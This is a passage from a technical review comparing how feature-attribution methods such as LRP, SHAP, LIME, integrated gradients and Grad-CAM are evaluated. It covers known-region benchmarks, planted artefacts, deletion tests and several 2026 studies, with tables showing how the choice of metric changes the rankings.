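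The scores also depend on the network. LRP's mass share rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on questions that the network answered with very high confidence. Arras and colleagues suggest that when the network is less confident, its answer may depend on several objects, so a correct explanation would highlight more than the target. But more capable networks don't always get better scores. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found this for larger vision models, measuring rank accuracy against regions marked by experts.

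### Larger known sets

When the known set grows from the target object to all objects, SmoothGrad's mass share rises from 0.60 to 0.73 but its rank accuracy falls from 0.49 to 0.34. A few very high attribution scores can make the two metrics move in opposite directions.

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels. The target object covers 50 of them, and all the objects together cover 200. A map gives 40 of the target's pixels a score of 10 and every other pixel a small random score that averages 0.1.

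| Known set | Mass share | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target object (50 pixels) | 401/496 = 0.81 | about 40/50 = 0.80 |
| All objects (200 pixels) | 416/496 = 0.84 | about 67/200 = 0.33 |

The 40 high scores make up most of the total, so the mass share is high for either known set. But rank accuracy for all objects uses the 200 highest-scoring pixels, and 160 of these rank that high only because of random noise. Most of those 160 fall on the background.

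Very high scores on a few background pixels would have the opposite effect, lowering the mass share far more than the rank accuracy.

The correlation between the two metrics across the eleven methods falls to 0.76 when the known set contains all objects. The top-ranked methods also change. Integrated gradients has the highest mass share, 0.97, and a simple version of LRP has the highest rank accuracy, 0.76.

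Comparing the mass on the two known sets shows where each method misplaces it. Integrated gradients puts 26% of its mass (0.97 − 0.71) on the wrong objects and only 3% on the background. Guided backpropagation puts 14% on the wrong objects and 28% on the background. Someone who wants to know which object the network used might prefer guided backpropagation's mistakes, because mass on a uniform grey background is easier to dismiss than mass on a second object.

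For the complex questions, the right known set is less clear. Suppose a question asks whether any object is the same size as the brown sphere. The narrowest mask contains only the brown sphere. The next adds the objects of the same size, and the third adds every object that any step of the reasoning picks out, such as the other spheres. The widest contains all the objects. Each cell of the table gives the mass share, then the rank accuracy.

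| Known set | LRP | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely identified objects | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Plus the last set of objects selected | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 0.23 |
| Plus objects from every other step | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| All objects | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.34 / 0.42 |

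Each mask contains the one above it, so the mass shares can only rise. LRP's lead over integrated gradients shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04 and then disappears. SmoothGrad's rank accuracy hardly changes, which means it gets worse relative to chance, because a larger mask is easier to hit by chance. Arras and colleagues report that the order of the methods stays largely the same. That is true overall, but LRP can look clearly better or slightly worse than integrated gradients, depending on the mask.

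They left counting questions out of these results because the network answered them less reliably. They also left out questions about whether an object exists when the answer was no, since the picture then has no obvious object to highlight. Another problem is that their masks exclude shadows, which the network could use to recognise shapes. Lee and colleagues allow for a similar problem in their image tests by widening each mask by three pixels, so that a method doesn't lose mass share for highlighting an object's edge.

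### Planted artefacts and planted articles

Zhou and colleagues used label reassignment, which gave better evidence than CLEVR-XAI did that the networks relied on the known region. They trained 100 networks, each on photographs of two similar bird species with randomly assigned labels. They added an artefact to the photographs labelled positive: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. In 70% of the runs, accuracy exceeded 95%, which was possible only by using the artefact.

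SHAP had the highest average mass share of the five methods, at 69% where chance was 40%. But none of the methods consistently came close to 100%, and SHAP's results varied greatly between artefacts.

This experiment can't show whether another metric would rank the methods differently, because it used only mass share. Zhou and colleagues did check whether each method's mass share changed when it should. A network has to rely more on the artefact as its accuracy rises during training, so the mass share should rise too. It clearly did for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and artefact. In another 120 runs, they made the original labels increasingly informative, which lets a network rely less on the artefact. SHAP's mass share on watermarks fell as expected, but on other artefacts even SHAP often didn't follow this pattern.

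They also varied how visible the artefact was. A good explanation should highlight a faint watermark as strongly as a bold one if the network relies equally on both. SHAP did better on bolder watermarks, but developers need more help with faint ones, which are harder to see.

The attributions were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks look for the watermark and predict the negative class by default when they don't find one. Methods such as LIME can also hide an existing watermark more easily than they can create a missing one.

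*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar difference for features inside a language model. It used 100 pairs of inputs that differ by a small edit, and tested whether attributions ranked the edited features above randomly chosen ones. The metric was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that an edited feature scores higher than a random one, so guessing would give 0.50. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something but only 0.52 when it removed something. The model's output moved in the expected direction slightly more often for removals (77%) than for insertions (70%), so a weaker response from the model probably doesn't explain the difference.

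For text, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of attention mass that fell on the planted articles in beer reviews. In the first run, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, which gives a score below 0.01 after correcting for chance. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles.

They then trained each model ten more times. The table shows the average share of attention over the 11 runs, its standard deviation, and the fraction of words in each group.

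| Data set | Informative articles | Fraction of words | Uninformative articles | Fraction of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles informative | 10.3% ± 2.4% | 7.9% | none | none |
| First half informative | 15.9% ± 25.7% | 4.1% | 5.9% ± 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Second half informative | 12.0% ± 8.4% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

A standard deviation of 25.7% around an average of 15.9% suggests that one run was very different from the others. If one run put 95% of its attention on informative articles and the other ten put 8% there, the average would be 15.9% and the standard deviation about 26%. Zhou and colleagues did see one model attend only to the informative articles, but the pattern didn't persist when they retrained it. Someone who evaluated only that run would have concluded that attention works extremely well. When the second half was informative, the uninformative articles received slightly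 more attention on average, so even a share well above chance didn't show which articles mattered.

### Precision and recall in a network built by hand

Mass share doesn't measure coverage. Zhang and colleagues reported soft precision and soft recall separately for their colour-counting network.

Grad-CAM had high recall for the pixels that support the prediction, but enlarging its coarse map to the size of the image blurred the map and reduced precision. Extremal perturbation, which searches for a region of the image that preserves the output, also had high recall, but its precision was low because the region included pixels that didn't contribute. DeepSHAP had low precision and recall when positive and negative scores were evaluated separately, so it passed only when signs were ignored.

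A developer can therefore use extremal perturbation to narrow down where a watermark might be, but shouldn't conclude that everything it highlights matters.

Grad-CAM passed this test but came last on mass share in CLEVR-XAI. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues scored Grad-CAM only on positive features and smoothed the known set to allow for its coarse maps. The objects in CLEVR-XAI are often small, and its masks have sharp edges, so blurring lowers the score much more. Mass share also doesn't measure whether a method covers the whole object, which Grad-CAM did well in the colour-counting test.

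Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed with the true baseline, mainly because its precision improved. The true baseline matches the images' dark grey background, which has a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Background pixels therefore don't change between the true baseline and the image, so they score exactly zero, whereas with a black baseline they each change by 20 and can receive a score.

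LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into patches. It failed at the usual pass mark of 0.5 with one common algorithm, passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6 with another, and passed at both with a newer segmentation model.

### Tests that delete features

Developers without a known set of important features often rely on deletion tests and their variants. The insertion test starts with an empty image, adds pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution, and measures how fast the output rises. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches each group's total attribution.

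Zhang and colleagues checked these tests against a network whose important pixels they knew. They built two versions of the network. One ignores unfamiliar colours, and the other reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might react to an image with pieces missing. For each version, they ranked the attribution methods by F1 on the positive features and compared that ranking with the one each test gave.

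| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

These are rank correlations, so 0.02 means the insertion test's ranking was essentially unrelated to the correct one. Unfamiliar inputs explain part of the problem, since all three correlations rise when the network ignores them, but insertion still reaches only 0.42. The exact values are uncertain because there were so few methods to rank, though all three tests improved.

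Part of the remaining disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Insertion depends mainly on the order of the pixels, so a method can do well by ranking a few decisive ones first. F1 also penalises a method for giving those pixels much higher scores than others that matter just as much.

Disagreements of this kind have affected published conclusions. Arras and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed an earlier test of whether attributions change when a network's weights are randomised. In CLEVR-XAI, guided backpropagation was among the better methods and Grad-CAM was one of the two worst. In another test, which involved deleting the top features and retraining the network, integrated gradients did no better than random. Arras and colleagues think both tests are too far removed from the original model and task. They may be right about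 retraining, but the randomisation test checks whether attributions depend on what the network has learned, and theirs doesn't. A method that only outlined objects could score well on object masks whatever the network had learned.

The 2025 study *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* compared the two kinds of evaluation on artificial time series. Each series has 150 time steps of random noise with a pattern added at a random position, and the known important features are the time steps the pattern covers. In four of the eight data sets, the pattern is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long. The study evaluated gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion (hiding parts of the input and recording the change) with the chance-corrected area under the precision-recall curve and with a deletion score.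 The deletion score measures how much more the prediction falls when the highest-scoring time steps are replaced first than when the lowest-scoring ones are.

The area was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, but the deletion score was higher for class 0 in six of them. For individual series, the average correlation between the two metrics ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the data set and class.

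The metrics also rank the three methods differently. Averaging the study's detailed results over all data sets, classes and models gives:

| Method | Chance-corrected area | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.30 | about 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The gradient has a small lead in area but ranks last on the deletion score, with a large deficit.

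It isn't clear which metric is right here, because the models may not use the whole window. To detect a sudden shift in level, for example, a model may need only the moment when the level changes. An attribution that highlights that moment would be correct but would have low recall, which would reduce the area. Because of this problem, which the study acknowledges, the results are better evidence that the metrics disagree than that the deletion score is wrong.

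### Benchmarks from 2026

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on artificial tables with 20 features, of which five or six determine the label. The paper's own method multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a filtered gradient. The filter removes directions in which the network's gradients rarely point across the training data.

He measured top-*k* precision, with *k* set to the number of informative features, and the attribution mass on the other features, which is 1 minus the mass share. The table shows precision, then mass share.

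| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 / 0.934 | 0.514 / 0.756 | 0.521 / 0.598 |
| SHAP | 0.801 / 0.840 | 0.515 / 0.591 | 0.478 / 0.504 |
| LIME | 0.915 / 0.828 | 0.423 / 0.381 | 0.367 / 0.371 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 / 0.755 | 0.441 / 0.547 | 0.463 / 0.474 |

On the linear task, LIME ranks first on precision but third on mass share. It puts 17% of its mass on the 15 irrelevant features, or about 1% on each. Scores that small rarely reach the top five, so they barely affect precision, but together they lower LIME's mass share. But LIME's lead on precision is only 0.02, and precision varied by about 0.05 between the four repetitions, so the lead might disappear with more data.

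On the sparse task, SHAP and AGOP-IxG have almost the same precision but very different mass shares. Precision may be the less reliable metric here. The score for one of the three classes is sin(*x*₀) + *x*₁², so only two features have a correct attribution above zero, but *k* is 5. The other three places in the correct top five depend on how the software breaks ties between zeros. A method could rank both important features first and still get a precision of 0.4. This may partly explain why no method exceeded 0.52 on either nonlinear task.

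The known sets come from the rules that generated the data, and Katakam did not independently verify that the networks followed these rules. But he left out inputs that the network classified wrongly, because it may have used other features for those. He also removed the top features from two real data sets and retrained the network. In this test, AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on one data set and third on the other. This doesn't refute the results on individual predictions, because the gaps between methods were tiny and the test uses feature rankings averaged over a whole data set. However, AGOP-IxG has so far shown an advantage only on artificial data.

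Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods in September 2026, though not all on every type of data. They compared attributions with the measured effect of removing each part of the input, rather than with a list of important features. Their similarity metric scales the attribution and the measured importance to sum to 1 each, then adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature. They also used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attribution is from the measured distribution, and, for images and time series, an area under the ROC curve.

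On silhouettes of birds, the choice of metric reversed the ranking:

| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | Area under ROC curve (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME had the lowest similarity of the six methods tested on silhouettes but did best on the other two metrics. It splits the image into patches that separate the bird from the background, so it almost always scores the bird higher than the background. But it doesn't divide the credit correctly among the wings, tail and other parts, which lowers its similarity. LIME would be the best choice of the six for a developer who wants to know whether the network uses the bird at all.

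The similarity ranking is also less informative than it looks, because a difference of 0.002 between two averages is meaningless when the scores vary so widely. The gradient's scores averaged 0.378, with a standard deviation of 0.427. That is close to the largest possible spread for a metric between 0 and 1, so most images must have scored near 0 or near 1.

On the other data, the metrics agreed on the best method. RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records the effect, scored best on all three metrics for time series. The gradient scored best on both metrics for tables, though the way importance was measured there favoured it.

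*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, November 2026), the most recent of these comparisons, tested 15 methods with nine metrics on three collections of photographs. Several recent methods replace the straight line in integrated gradients with a curved path produced by an image generator. Kavak and Wachinger found no consistent benefit from the curved path. They got better results by keeping the straight line, starting from random noise instead of a black image, and averaging over 16 such starting points.

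Their known sets were boxes around objects in ImageNet and outlines of cats and dogs. They didn't establish that the networks used the whole object, or that they used only the object, so these scores partly measure plausibility. The chance level for ImageNet boxes is also high.

Three of the nine metrics use these known sets. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, so it is precision with *k* = 1. Another measures how many of a fixed number of top-scoring pixels lie on the object, and the third is rank accuracy. Faithfulness metrics include the insertion and deletion tests. A final metric compares the maps for two classes. A value near 1 means the map hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain.

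| Method | Pointing game | Rank accuracy | Insertion | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
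| Guided backpropagation (one network only) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

The pointing game and rank accuracy can rank the same method very differently. Of the 13 configurations tested on both networks, blur integrated gradients, which starts from a blurred copy of the image, is third on the pointing game and 12th on rank accuracy. The absolute gradient is last on the pointing game and fourth on rank accuracy. The pointing game checks only the highest pixel, which in a gradient map is often a stray one in the background, even if a larger group of top pixels lies mostly on the object.

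Across the 13 configurations, the rank correlation is only about 0.45 between the pointing game and rank accuracy, and 0.43 between rank accuracy and insertion. In this comparison, the pointing game and rank accuracy therefore agree no better than rank accuracy and insertion do, even though the first two use the same known set and insertion is a deletion-style test. However, the insertion averages also include a collection of flower photographs without outlines.

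A good score on object masks isn't enough to show that an attribution method works. Guided backpropagation's maps land on the object as reliably as those of the best methods, but they are almost identical whichever class they are meant to explain. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that it acts like a detector of edges and foreground objects. A photograph with one large object can't reveal this problem, because a map that highlights the object scores well even if it ignores the class. CLEVR-XAI is a harder test because the question determines which of several objects matters.

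The noise baselines came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two, so the choice of metric hardly matters for this method. The metrics disagreed mainly about the methods ranked below it. *ShapBPT* (2026) also found agreement, across four metrics, using an ideal model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. With the same computing budget, patches that follow the image's content scored better on all four than patches cut along straight lines. Every pixel of the object counts equally in that model and no other pixel counts, so the object has no unneeded parts that an explanation could leave out to improve its precision.
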